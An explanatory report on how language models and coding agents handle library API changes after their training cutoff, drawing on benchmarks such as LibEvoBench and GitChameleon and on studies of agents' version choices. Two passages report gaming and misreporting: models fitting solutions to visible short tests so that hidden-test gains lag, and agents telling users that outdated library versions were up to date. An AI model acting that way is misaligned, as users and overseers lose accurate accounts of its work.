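# Whether AI systems can adapt to changed software tools and outdated documentation without retraining

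## What goes out of date and what a trained model can do about it

A large language model is a program that writes text, including code, using patterns learned from an enormous collection of writing. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the weights stay fixed afterward. The training data contains nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff, so anything that happened later is missing from the weights, however capable the model is.

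Much of what people use models for keeps changing after the models' training cutoff. Programming tools get new releases every few months, and textbooks, guidelines and reference works get new editions. Software is probably the easiest place to study the problem, since releases are dated, developers list what they changed, and incorrect code often fails when someone runs it.

A model's knowledge of software can go out of date within two months of its training cutoff. The reference page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. On June 21, NumPy (2026), the project behind a widely used Python library for numerical work, released version 2.5.0, which ended the grace period for many features that the 2.0 releases had marked as outdated. GPT-6 Astra cannot have learned of that release in training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* is listed with a training data cutoff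 of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, so it was at least two months behind when it was released. Schmid and McDonald (2026) point out in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* that Google DeepMind's models have no knowledge of themselves when they are trained. A Gemini model that writes code for calling Gemini can therefore recall only earlier Gemini models from training.

Whether a model with fixed weights can work correctly with things that changed after its training cutoff depends a good deal on the kind of change.

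### One line of code across several versions

A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs use. Its API, or application programming interface, consists of the functions, parameters and rules by which they use it. Here a short program calls `np.trapz`, a function in NumPy's API that estimates the area under a curve:

```python
# The project's requirements.txt contains the line: numpy==1.26.4

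import numpy as np

heights = np.array([0.0, 1.0, 4.0])
area = np.trapz(heights)    # 3.0
```

The file `requirements.txt` lists the libraries that a Python project needs. A line such as `numpy==1.26.4` pins the version, so everyone who installs the project gets NumPy 1.26.4, even if newer versions exist.

With that pin, the code is correct. NumPy 2.0.0 deprecated `np.trapz` in favour of `np.trapezoid`, which means the old function still worked but was marked for removal. NumPy 2.4.0 removed it, so the last line of the program now stops with an error. A model that ignores the pin and uses `np.trapezoid` also causes an error, because that function does not exist in 1.26.4. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), a test of version knowledge, calls a function call "anachronistic" if it is correct for another version of a library but not for the one in use.

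Version numbers do not always show whether old code will still work. Under SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, the first (major) number rises when a release breaks old code, the second (minor) when it adds something compatible, and the third when it only fixes bugs. The document also recommends announcing a deprecation in at least one minor release before removing the function in a major one. NumPy gave plenty of warning about `np.trapz` but removed it in 2.4.0, a minor release. Treating the old call as safe because the major version had not changed would therefore lead a model to write broken code.

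Always writing code for the newest release doesn't work either. Cipollone and colleagues collected roughly 70,000 `requirements.txt` files from public projects and found pins spread over nearly the whole history of the libraries they examined, with many on versions several years old. The correct call depends on the version the project uses, which may be older or newer than the one the model learned best.

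### Four kinds of change

Library changes fall into four kinds, and they differ in what happens to code that somebody wrote before the change.

| Kind of change | Example | What happens to older code |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | NumPy 2.0.0 introduced `numpy.strings`, a group of functions for text | It runs as before |
| Renaming or changed parameters | The parameter `interpolation` of `numpy.percentile` became `method` | It runs during the deprecation period and fails from 2.4.0 |
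| Removal | NumPy 2.0.0 dropped `numpy.who`, with no direct replacement in the library | It fails |
| Changed behaviour under the same name | From NumPy 2.0.0, `np.float32(3) + 3.` gives a 32-bit number where it used to give a 64-bit one | It runs and gives a different result |

A change is loud if it makes old code fail with an error, and silent if old code still runs but gives a different result. Removals are loud, and so are renamings once the old name is gone. Changes in behaviour are usually silent. The release notes for NumPy 2.0.0 make the same distinction. Most of the breaking changes come with clear error messages that explain how to adapt, but the developers could not provide one for some changes in behaviour.

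The change in the last row of the table can make a long calculation lose precision without any visible warning, because a 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits and a 64-bit one about sixteen. NumPy's 2.0 migration guide mentions this loss and adds that errors or overflows are possible with whole numbers.

A plainer case comes from pandas, a Python library for tables of data. If a program takes one column out of a table with `subset = df["foo"]` and then changes the first value in `subset`, versions before 3.0 change the table `df` too. In 3.0, `df` keeps its old value, as the before-and-after code in pandas' *Migration Guides* shows. A program that relied on the old behaviour keeps running without a warning, but its table now contains stale numbers. pandas does give a warning when a program selects and changes the values in one line.

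Software makers can temporarily provide warnings about silent changes. pandas 2.x had a mode that printed warnings about the coming behaviour, but the setting has no effect in 3.0, so it helps only people who turn it on before upgrading. NumPy offered a similar option, with a caution that it may flag many changes of no practical importance. Silent changes therefore have to be caught mainly through testing.

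Additions are a slightly awkward fit because old code still works after a new function is added. A model can keep writing the longer code indefinitely without having to learn about the function. An error occurs only when a model uses the new function in a project pinned to a version that predates it.

Not all researchers divide changes this way, which affects what their scores cover. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort changes into deprecation or removal, addition, and modification (a new name, new parameters or a new return type). The pandas change fits none of these categories. Cipollone and colleagues count a function as stable if its name and parameters stay the same across versions, so a function that behaves differently but keeps its signature would count as stable. By their count, between 33% and 71% of the functions in three major libraries changed name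 or parameters over the versions they covered.

### Why a model's memory has no dates in it

Remembered knowledge, which research papers usually call parametric knowledge, is what a model can produce from its weights alone. It is a blend of many years rather than a snapshot of the world on the day of the training cutoff.

The training text contains code and documentation from many versions of the same library, and the model gets little help in sorting them. In the example program, the call to `np.trapz` is in one file and the version pin that dates it is in another. A tutorial or forum answer may not mention a version at all. Cipollone and colleagues describe training as compressing all of this into a single set of weights with no explicit mechanism for keeping the periods apart, and they have measured the resulting errors.

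Newer collections also contain older material, since a copy of the web made in 2026 includes pages from 2016 that nobody took down. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish the cutoff a maker reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that a model's knowledge matches best. They estimated it by testing models on monthly versions of thousands of heavily edited Wikipedia articles and finding the month whose text each model predicted best. For several models, that month was years before the reported cutoff. They attribute the gap to old pages in new web collections and to imperfect removal of duplicates, which can leave many near-copies of an outdated article in the training data. Ai2, the research institute behind the open model Olmo, reports in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that its team could check the explanation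 for Olmo against the model's training documents, because they are public. Outsiders cannot do this for closed models.

Coverage is also uneven. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as solid on common topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. A library release from the last weeks before a cutoff is recent, and if the library is small, it is also niche. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for all the company's current models. NumPy 2.5.0 came out on the 21st of that month. Even if the training data included the release, it contained at most a few days' worth of writing about it, compared with nearly two decades of writing about earlier versions.

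### What "without retraining" allows

Retraining means any change to a model's weights. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and knowledge editing, which alters selected weights to change the model's answer about a particular fact. Adapting without retraining also rules out switching to a newer model, which has different weights.

Adapting without retraining includes anything that works through the context, which is the text a model receives while it works (instructions, documents and the results of tools). For example, a user may write "this project uses NumPy 2.4", a search system may fetch the release notes, or the model may run its code and read the error. The model may also read notes that it stored in an earlier session. Using these notes doesn't change the trained model, although it can look a lot like learning. If somebody deletes the file,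 the model loses access to what it recorded there.

Many users cannot retrain the model they use. OpenAI, for example, does not support fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, but it does support web search, file search, running code and connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data.

Old information remains in a model's weights when the context supplies new information. A contradiction between the two is called a memory conflict. Ashik and colleagues give the example of `scipy.histogram`, a function that a model may remember from the scientific library SciPy. The prompt contains a notice that SciPy has removed the function and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. The model then has to choose which of the two names to write.

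Most of this matters in practice because of coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. An agent can get current information in several ways. It reads an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of every session. It may also load a skill, which is a package of instructions and documents, when it judges the skill relevant. The skill that Schmid and McDonald built for Google's Gemini API describes the API's features, lists the current models and development kits, gives sample code and links to the full documentation, which the agent can then download. These materials can also become stale, meaning that they were right when written but a later change made them wrong. Schmid and McDonald worry that old skills left on users' machines could eventually do more harm than good.

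An agent's own tools can also change. Each tool comes with a description and a list of parameters. Interface drift is a change to either of these, or to the list of available tools, after the agent's deployment.

### Six separate abilities

Suppose a project has moved to NumPy 2.4.0, and a model that mostly remembers older code has to add a call to `numpy.percentile`. To do this reliably it needs several different things:

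1. Knowing versions: remembering that `interpolation` belongs to older releases and `method` to newer ones.
2. Noticing a gap: recognising that its memory may be wrong for 2.4.0, and looking the function up before writing the call.
3. Finding a current source: reaching the documentation for the right version, and not an old tutorial.
4. Believing the right source: following that documentation where it contradicts memory or another document. "Believing" is shorthand for what the model's code does, and implies nothing about an inner state.
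5. Applying it: writing a call that is correct in every detail, wherever the program needs one.
6. Checking the outcome: testing that the program does what it should. The tests that changed code must pass before anyone accepts it are its release check.

None of these guarantees the next. A model may be able to list the changes in NumPy 2.0 when asked and still write an old call in the middle of a long file, where nothing prompts it to consider versions. Cipollone and colleagues similarly argue that an agent looks something up only when it recognises that it doesn't know. An old call that still runs gives the agent no reason to check, so even perfect documentation wouldn't help at that point.

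A model can accept a documented change and still apply it incorrectly, so Ashik and colleagues measure the two separately. They first check whether the model's code adopts the change at all, for instance by calling the recommended new function, even incorrectly. If it does, they check whether the code runs. It may fail because the model picked the right function but invented a parameter for it. Code that runs may still be wrong, as the pandas example shows, so it's necessary to test the result as well as check for errors.

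One ability can also make up for the lack of another. If a model calls `np.trapz` under NumPy 2.4.0 and runs the code, the error shows that the call no longer works, so the model doesn't have to notice this beforehand. If an instruction file already contains the right call, the agent doesn't have to notice the change or search for the replacement. A skill helps only if the agent judges it relevant, and a web search helps only if the agent decides to search and then picks a good page. These differences make scores from different studies hard to compare. A model that does well with the correct page already in its context has shown that it can follow and apply documentation, but it might not have looked for that page on its own.

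## Testing what a model already knows about software versions

The simplest way to measure what a model remembers about software versions is to give it unfinished code, with no documentation or search tool, and see which call it writes next. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for deprecated functions. They listed 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from eight Python libraries. One pair is `torch.lstsq` and `torch.linalg.lstsq` from PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that called a function from one of these pairs, cut each off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line.

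The models were small or old by today's standards, and GPT-3.5 is the best known of them. Most of their completions called neither the deprecated function nor its replacement. Among those that called one of the two, 25% to 38% used the deprecated one, depending on the model.

The surrounding code made the biggest difference. The models used the deprecated function in 70% to 90% of the relevant completions when the original programmer had used it, but in only 9% to 18% when the programmer had used the replacement. For the six models with public weights, Wang and colleagues also compared how probable each name was at that point in the code. The deprecated name was more probable after old code, and the replacement after new code. So the models had often learned both names and wrote the one that fitted the preceding code.

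Larger models generally had higher rates of deprecated calls. The paper attributes such calls to old code in the training data and a lack of information about deprecation when the model writes code, but neither cause explains the effect of size. The cleanest comparison is between three sizes of Salesforce's CodeGen. From the smallest to the largest, the deprecated share rose from 24.9% to 34.2%. In old code it rose from 77.7% to 90.0%, but in new code only from 9.0% to 11.1%. The largest model also produced one of the two functions much more often in old code (20.7% of the time, against 7.9%), so old code made up more of the completions that counted. These figures suggest that the larger models were probably better at continuing whatever code they were given, including outdated code.

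Models had the most trouble telling old functions from new ones when the changes were small. PyTorch moved many functions without changing how programmers use them, and its deprecated share was around 50% to 70%, compared with below 20% for NumPy. Supplying the new name didn't guarantee a correct call. When Wang and colleagues automatically swapped in the replacement and had the model finish the line, at least 85% of the completions kept the new function, but only 31% to 48% matched the original line.

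The study doesn't specify a library version, so it cannot determine whether a deprecated call is wrong. For example, `torch.lstsq` is the right choice in a project pinned to PyTorch 1.8.

### The same libraries across 29 releases

Each question in LibEvoBench, which Cipollone and colleagues published in June 2026, concerns a specific library version. The benchmark contains about 124,000 questions covering 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The team installed each release, listed its functions and their parameters, and checked the list against the official documentation. A program can use this record to mark the answers without human judgement.

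The record also splits the functions into stable APIs, which keep the same name and parameters in every release covered, and evolving APIs, which appear, disappear or change their parameters at some point. If a model does well on stable APIs and worse on evolving ones, the difference is unlikely to come from a general weakness with the library. The test does not cover changes in a function's behavior that leave its name and parameters the same.

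There are three tasks:

- API calling: the model fills in a missing call in real code from a public project with a pinned version. In one item, a script prints "Compiling model ..." and then has `model = torch.` followed by a gap. The project uses PyTorch 2.2, and the answer is `compile`.
- API identification: the model gets a version, the first part of a function's path and a description, and has to name the function. For `scipy.fft.` and a description of the inverse fast Hankel transform, the answer is `ifht`.
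- Signature recall: the model gets a function's full name and a version, and has to write out all of its parameters from memory.

The first task comes in four levels, which differ in what the model sees besides the code.

| Level | Added to the code | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The function's name |
| L1 | A description of the function, with its name removed | The function's name |
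| L2 | The same description and a line such as `# requires: torch==2.2` | The function's name |
| L3 | The function's name and the version, but no description | The parameters |

A name has to match exactly. For parameters at L3, the score is the share of the correct parameters that the model wrote. The score for signature recall also drops if the model adds parameters that don't belong in the signature.

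Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models without tools and, in the main runs, without extended reasoning. The newest, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, so the tests don't cover today's leading models. All 13 scored 5.6 to 12.6 points lower on evolving APIs. The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of the models.

| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
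| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Results varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 on stable APIs and 80.1 on evolving ones when writing out SciPy signatures. But in NumPy code, some of the weaker models filled in evolving calls slightly better than stable ones. The team found the same overall pattern in three more libraries (Django, Transformers and aiohttp) using the second and third tasks.

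The gap is also wider for newer releases. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1 was 7.5 points worse on evolving APIs in the oldest release and 24.8 points worse in the newest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap grew from 5.6 to 11.5 points. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) mentions that accuracy on an earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, also fell for recent versions with little training coverage.

Knowledge cutoffs that predate recent releases explain only part of the decline. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every release in the test, and their gaps still grow. For models whose cutoff falls partway through the tested releases, scores on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points over releases from before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code using each version had accumulated by training time. They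 also point out that scores on stable APIs stay flat, but this is weaker evidence than the late cutoffs because a model can learn a stable call from code for any version.

### What the wrong answers look like

Adding a description of the function (L0 to L1) raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points across the models. Adding the version (L1 to L2) made almost no difference. Cipollone and colleagues call the models "version-oblivious" because they changed some of their answers when given a version, but the new answers were not much better.

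The types of error help explain this. Suppose the task is to estimate the area under a curve in NumPy 2.4.0, where the right function is `np.trapezoid`.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The function exists in this version but isn't the one wanted | `np.sum` |
| Anachronistic | The function exists in another version but not in this one | `np.trapz` |
| Unknown | The function doesn't exist in any recorded version | `np.area_under` |

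On evolving PyTorch functions at L2, GPT-5.1 gave the correct name 67.8% of the time. Another 15.1% of its answers were invalid, 15.9% were unknown and 0.5% were anachronistic. Anachronistic names were rare for every model. The label "invalid" is slightly confusing, since the function is real and the code may well run.

This may look inconsistent with the many deprecated calls in the 2024 study, but a deprecated function usually still exists for a few releases, during which LibEvoBench counts it as invalid. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models fall back on common functions that work in most versions, which hides their lack of version knowledge.

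Anachronistic errors are more common in parameters. When the models wrote out PyTorch signatures, 12.2% of GPT-5.1's parameters and 6.3% of GPT-5.5's belonged to a different version. In real calls at L3, the share was below 3% for all models, probably because a call needs only a few parameters and a model can leave out the ones it is less likely to get right.

Naming the version brought no benefit in the comparison between L1 and L2, but that comparison covers only function names, where there were hardly any anachronistic errors to remove. The parameter tasks always include the version, so the benchmark doesn't test whether naming it helps there.

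Models do remember when some software features were added. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a programming task whose hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description never mentioned. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, a web framework. It was added in 4.1. OpenAI cites this as evidence that the model had seen the test material in training, which is a risk for any benchmark made from public code. Cipollone and colleagues can't rule out the same problem in their benchmark, but they argue that memorised code would have produced equally good scores for every version.

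### Bigger models, newer models and more reasoning

Larger models score higher, but they still do worse on evolving APIs than on stable ones. Qwen3.5, a model family from Alibaba, comes in three sizes that share the same training data. From the smallest to the largest, the score rose from 54.7 to 68.9 on evolving APIs and from 63.3 to 80.2 on stable APIs, a larger increase. Scores for all three sizes fall at nearly the same rate as releases become more recent.

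GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all scored about 72 on evolving APIs, and GPT-5.4 then scored 86.4. The gap between scores on stable and evolving APIs fell from about 12 points to 5.6. Anthropic's and Google's newer models also improved, but by less. Cipollone and colleagues describe the problem as structural, meaning that it comes from how developers train models. That may be right, but the gap roughly halved within one model series and could shrink further. Their results cannot show whether it has done so in models released since.

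Extended reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, helped a little. The team repeated the PyTorch tests on three models with reasoning turned on, at roughly ten times the cost. The gap in the newest release fell from 24.8 to 21.7 points for GPT-5.1 and from 11.5 to 10.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning, naming the version added 1.7 to 2.8 points on evolving APIs, compared with at most 1.6 without it. This makes sense if the information is missing from the weights, since thinking for longer cannot supply a parameter name the model never learned.

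### How the SEUS score works

Cipollone and colleagues combine their results into a Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each release, they take the score on stable APIs, *S*, and the score on evolving APIs, *E*, and compute the harmonic mean:

$$B = \frac{2SE}{S + E}$$

The harmonic mean is an average that leans toward the lower of two numbers, so a model can't fully make up for poor results on evolving APIs with good ones on stable APIs. They then subtract two penalties and average over all *N* combinations of library and task:

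$$\mathrm{SEUS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum \left( \bar{B} - 0.5\,\sigma_E - 0.5\,A \right)$$

Here $\bar{B}$ is the average of *B* over the releases, $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation of *E* (how much it varies from release to release), and *A* is the percentage of anachronistic answers on evolving APIs.

For GPT-5.4, the averages are 92.0 and 86.4, and the published penalties are 2.0 and 1.0:

$$\frac{2 \times 92.0 \times 86.4}{92.0 + 86.4} \approx 89.1, \qquad 89.1 - 2.0 - 1.0 = 86.1$$

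The published score is 86.0. The small difference arises because the team computes the harmonic means before averaging and rounds the results. The published penalties already include the factor of one half. GPT-4.1's listed penalty, for example, is 4.5 points, half its standard deviation of 9.0.

GPT-5.4 ranks just above GPT-5.5 (85.1) because its results vary less between releases. Otherwise, the penalties hardly affect the order of the models, which stayed almost the same under 25 different weightings. Using the harmonic mean also makes little difference, since the ordinary average for GPT-5.4 would be 89.2. SEUS therefore mostly measures overall accuracy, and the gap between stable and evolving APIs measures version knowledge more directly.

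### Running the code

Because LibEvoBench matches names, it would count an answer as wrong even if it used a different function that did the job just as well. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *GitChameleon 2.0* by running the code. They wrote 328 problems about documented changes in 26 Python libraries, and they test each solution with the exact library version the problem specifies. Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, so most of the models tested had probably seen them in training.

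One problem asks for the logarithm of a standard statistical function in PyTorch 1.9.0, using another library if PyTorch doesn't have it. PyTorch added a suitable function only in 1.11, so the correct solution uses SciPy. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a PyTorch method that doesn't exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated the function first and then took the logarithm, which fails for very negative numbers because the intermediate result rounds to zero. Claude's mistake is more about numerical precision than versions, so a failure on this benchmark doesn't always mean that a model lacks version knowledge.

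The best models solved between 48% and 51% of the problems on their own, with OpenAI's o1 at the top. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects, and o1's score fell from 51.2% to 41.2%. Models did worst on problems about new features and best on those about changed behaviour, which were the rarest kind. Unlike in LibEvoBench, the release year made little difference for most models, perhaps because nearly all the versions were old enough for plenty of code to exist.

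Misra and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In the first, a search system added three documents from a collection of relevant documentation to the prompt. In the second, a model that had failed received the error from a short test and tried again. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Alone | With documentation | With error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
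| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 48.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8 | 37.8 | 67.7 |

Documentation helped the larger models more than the smaller ones. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best result with documentation, at 59.4%. Documentation could help more than this result shows, because the search found only about half of the documents the team had marked as relevant.

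Error feedback helped all of these models more, and GPT-4.1 nano doubled its score. But some of the gain came from fitting the solution to the short test. GPT-4.1 rose from 49.1% to 76.8% on the short tests, whose results it could see, but only from 48.5% to 63.4% on the hidden tests that decide the score. The method also requires someone to have written a test.

Web search alone was disappointing. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems without tools, but only 24% to 34% as an agent with a search tool. When it could also run code, it solved 33% to 50%, depending on the search tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40% to 44% with search alone and 51% to 55% when it could also run code. Ready-made coding assistants with both internet access and a terminal were not clearly better. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.8%, the same as the model without tools.

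An AI assistant called Zencoder had to determine whether PyTorch 1.10 included a particular mathematical function. It searched the web several times, found no clear answer, and wrote its own version, which was too inaccurate for large numbers. The function did exist, and checking an installed copy of PyTorch 1.10 would have shown this.

All of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark's project page (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) has no results for newer models. It still lists 51.2% as the best result for a model alone and 59.4% as the best with documentation.

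### Do tests without tools understate agents?

An agent can search for documentation, inspect the installed library and run its code. A test that allows none of this could underestimate how well agents perform in practice. The GitChameleon results partly support this concern, since models did much better after seeing an error.

Cipollone and colleagues reply that agents still write most calls from memory, sometimes hundreds in a single file, and have no reason to look up an outdated call that still runs. To test this, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool and extended reasoning for 16,444 PyTorch questions that all stated the version, and the model never used the tool.

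The set-up probably contributed to that striking result. The team told the model to output only the missing code, and gave it no project to explore and no way to run anything. They leave tests of complete agents to future work.

The study's error counts give a rough idea of how much running the code could help. About half of the wrong names that GPT-5.1 gave for evolving PyTorch functions did not exist in the version in use, so they would normally cause an error when the program reached them. An agent that runs its code would have a good chance of fixing those. The other half were real functions. Some may have been good alternatives, and finding the rest would require testing the program's output.

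## Recognising that remembered knowledge is out of date

An agent working on a project can see several signs that a library has changed since its training. The table lists them from strongest to weakest, taking as its example an agent that has an April 2026 knowledge cutoff and remembers `np.trapz`.

| Signal | Example | What the agent still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Import or type error | `from numpy import trapz` fails under NumPy 2.4.0 | What to use instead |
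| Deprecation warning | `np.trapz` still works under 2.0.0, with a warning | When the function will disappear |
| Unfamiliar installed version | The project has NumPy 2.5.0, and the agent remembers nothing after 2.4 | Which functions changed |
| Dated changelog | The June 2026 release notes list removed features | Whether the project uses any of them |
| Today's date | It is December 2026 | Whether the library changed at all |
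| The model's own uncertainty | The model gives the name `trapz` a low probability | Whether the name is outdated or just rare |

The order mostly reflects how hard each signal is to miss. An error stops the program even if the agent wasn't looking for one. A changelog may describe the exact change, but the agent has to open it first.

### Errors, warnings and version numbers

Python raises an import error when code imports a name that the library doesn't have, and a type error when code passes a parameter that a function doesn't accept. Either error may mean that the agent's knowledge is out of date, but a typo can also cause it. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined what coding agents did after 2,034 failures in real sessions. The most common next step was to read code (31%). In 20% of cases the agent tried the same thing again, and in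 only 5.4% did it turn to documentation first. Many of these failures probably had nothing to do with changed libraries, so these figures are only a rough guide to how agents respond to an outdated call.

Deprecation warnings are easy to overlook because the code still works. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) describes how tests pass while the warnings go unread, until a later release removes the deprecated function. Tests may also replace an outside library with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. The mock still accepts an old call after the real library has removed it.

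Toolmakers can make these warnings more prominent. Version 12.24.0 of pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, lists deprecated packages at the end of each installation. It also has a command that fails if there are any, so an automatic check can stop when it finds one. These features cover whole packages, not single functions such as `np.trapz`.

An unfamiliar version number is good evidence that an agent's knowledge is out of date, but the agent has to check it against the versions it remembers. It then needs the changelog to find out what changed. Only 22 of the 3,033 interactions with documentation that Gao and Chen recorded involved a changelog, and in half of those the agent was writing the changelog rather than reading it.

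### Whether models know the date and their own cutoff

An agent could also reason that if its knowledge ends in April and it is now December, a library with frequent releases has probably changed. The agent needs both dates for this, and models can be wrong about either.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. They compared these dates with the cutoff each model's maker had published and the cutoff the model gave when asked.

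| Model | Model's answer | Maker's date | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

None of the models gave a later cutoff date than its maker did, and several gave dates more than a year too early. Underestimating is safer because it gives a model more reason to look things up. The models also differed in how often they declined to answer questions about events after their last measured drop, with Claude Sonnet 4 declining 95% and gpt-oss-120b 32%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

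Without a date in its context, a model may also assume that the present is close to its training cutoff, even if months or years have passed. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave 13 open models phrases such as "In 2024 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "will" as the next word. The models switched from "was" to "will" at a year that was, on average, within ten months of the end of their training data.

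Telling models the date only partly fixed this. In 94.6% of cases, a date in the prompt changed the year that models gave when asked, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. The models were small and the experiment didn't involve code, but a model may be able to repeat today's date correctly and still write as if it were earlier. LibEvoBench found that version numbers also had little effect on which functions models chose, although the cause may be different.

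*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell what they know, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and interest rates. Models answered each question twice, once normally and once with a choice between claiming to know the answer and admitting to a guess. GPT-5 got 76% of the main set right but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. On facts it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. It also said it didn't know any of the facts dated after its knowledge ended.

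If GPT-5 searched whenever it said it did not know something, it would make many unnecessary searches but miss few recent facts. Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem. Its accuracy was no better than guessing for facts from after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts from the next seven quarters.

These results don't transfer directly to software, because they concern facts about the past, which don't change. A model that correctly remembers Intel's closing price for January 2021 will always be right about it. But it can remember `np.trapz` just as accurately, and have good reason to be confident, yet be wrong about the current release.

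### Old calls that still run

As Cipollone and colleagues argue, an old call that still runs gives an agent no reason to look anything up. It also passes static checks, which examine code without running it.

The model's uncertainty may not help either, since old tools are often the most familiar. In Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026), developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz describes a test with the SharePoint Framework, a toolkit for building SharePoint extensions. Its developers were about to replace an old project generator with a new command-line tool. When asked to set up a project, an agent used the old generator from memory. It did so even when the request named the new tool, because it took the name as a loose description of the old one.

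In one case, the model's written reasoning raised the possibility that a new tool might have come out, but the model then chose the established one. Mastykarz concludes that a model's confidence depends on how much text about a tool was in its training data, not on how recent that text was. He gives no measurements, but this would explain why the agent rejected the right answer after raising it.

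Cipollone and colleagues claim that an agent looks something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. This is a little too strong, because agents also open documents when they haven't run into a problem, and a developer can tell an agent to check versions or install a program that does it. The claim still applies to any approach that waits for an error or for the agent to doubt what it remembers, and it matters most for changes that cause no error.

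### Installing old versions

Installing an outdated version of a library affects all the code that the agent writes afterwards. Valentina Koniukhova (2026), in *Coding Agents Keep Installing the Old Version of Your Library*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini tasks involving 20 libraries that had changed in 2026, asking for the current version without giving its number. For 11 of the libraries, the agents could end up with the wrong version, for example because the package registry still labelled the old package `latest`. The agents ended up with the current version in 32 of the 66 runs involving these libraries. They succeeded in all six runs for Video.js, but in none for Hedera or LadybugDB.

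In most cases the old version worked, and the agent reported it to the user as up to date. Cipollone and colleagues' argument predicts this. But Koniukhova mostly picked libraries with major changes and ran each agent only twice per library in this comparison, so the rate for ordinary projects could be much lower. For the other nine libraries, the registry supplied the new version automatically. Outdated memory may not have caused every failure, since an agent that trusts the registry's `latest` label has made a reasonable check.

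An agent can even install an old version when it knows the number of the new one. Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026) explains how this happened with `npx`, a command that downloads and runs a JavaScript package:

1. The agent ran `npx` without specifying a version.
2. The machine had a version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, that recent SharePoint Framework releases didn't support.
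3. `npx` therefore went back through older releases until it found one with no stated limits on Node, which it treated as compatible with everything.
4. It ran version 1.11.0, from July 2020, instead of 1.23.0.

The agent had correctly identified 1.23.0 as the latest version, but when the command succeeded, it carried on without checking that the version it got was the one it expected. Better knowledge of versions wouldn't have helped.

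Studies of public code are more reassuring. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) covers 26,760 changes that agents proposed to public projects. Agents rarely added new libraries, and their versioning practices were "unexpectedly strong" when they did. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) is less favourable. When agents added or updated a library, they chose a version with an already known security flaw in 2.46% of cases, more often than human programmers did. Agents in both studies could still have chosen many old versions, because a version can be several years old without having a known flaw.

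A separate program can also check versions, so the agent doesn't have to notice that its knowledge is out of date. CHAINS, a research project at the Swedish university KTH, built one called yul. When Claude Code writes or edits a list of required libraries, yul checks each exact version that was added or changed against the package registry. If a version is outdated, yul blocks the edit and gives the model the current version number, and the model tries again. The accompanying paper, *YUL* (2026), says that prompting agents to prefer the latest stable release is a weak solution, because they may still use an old one.

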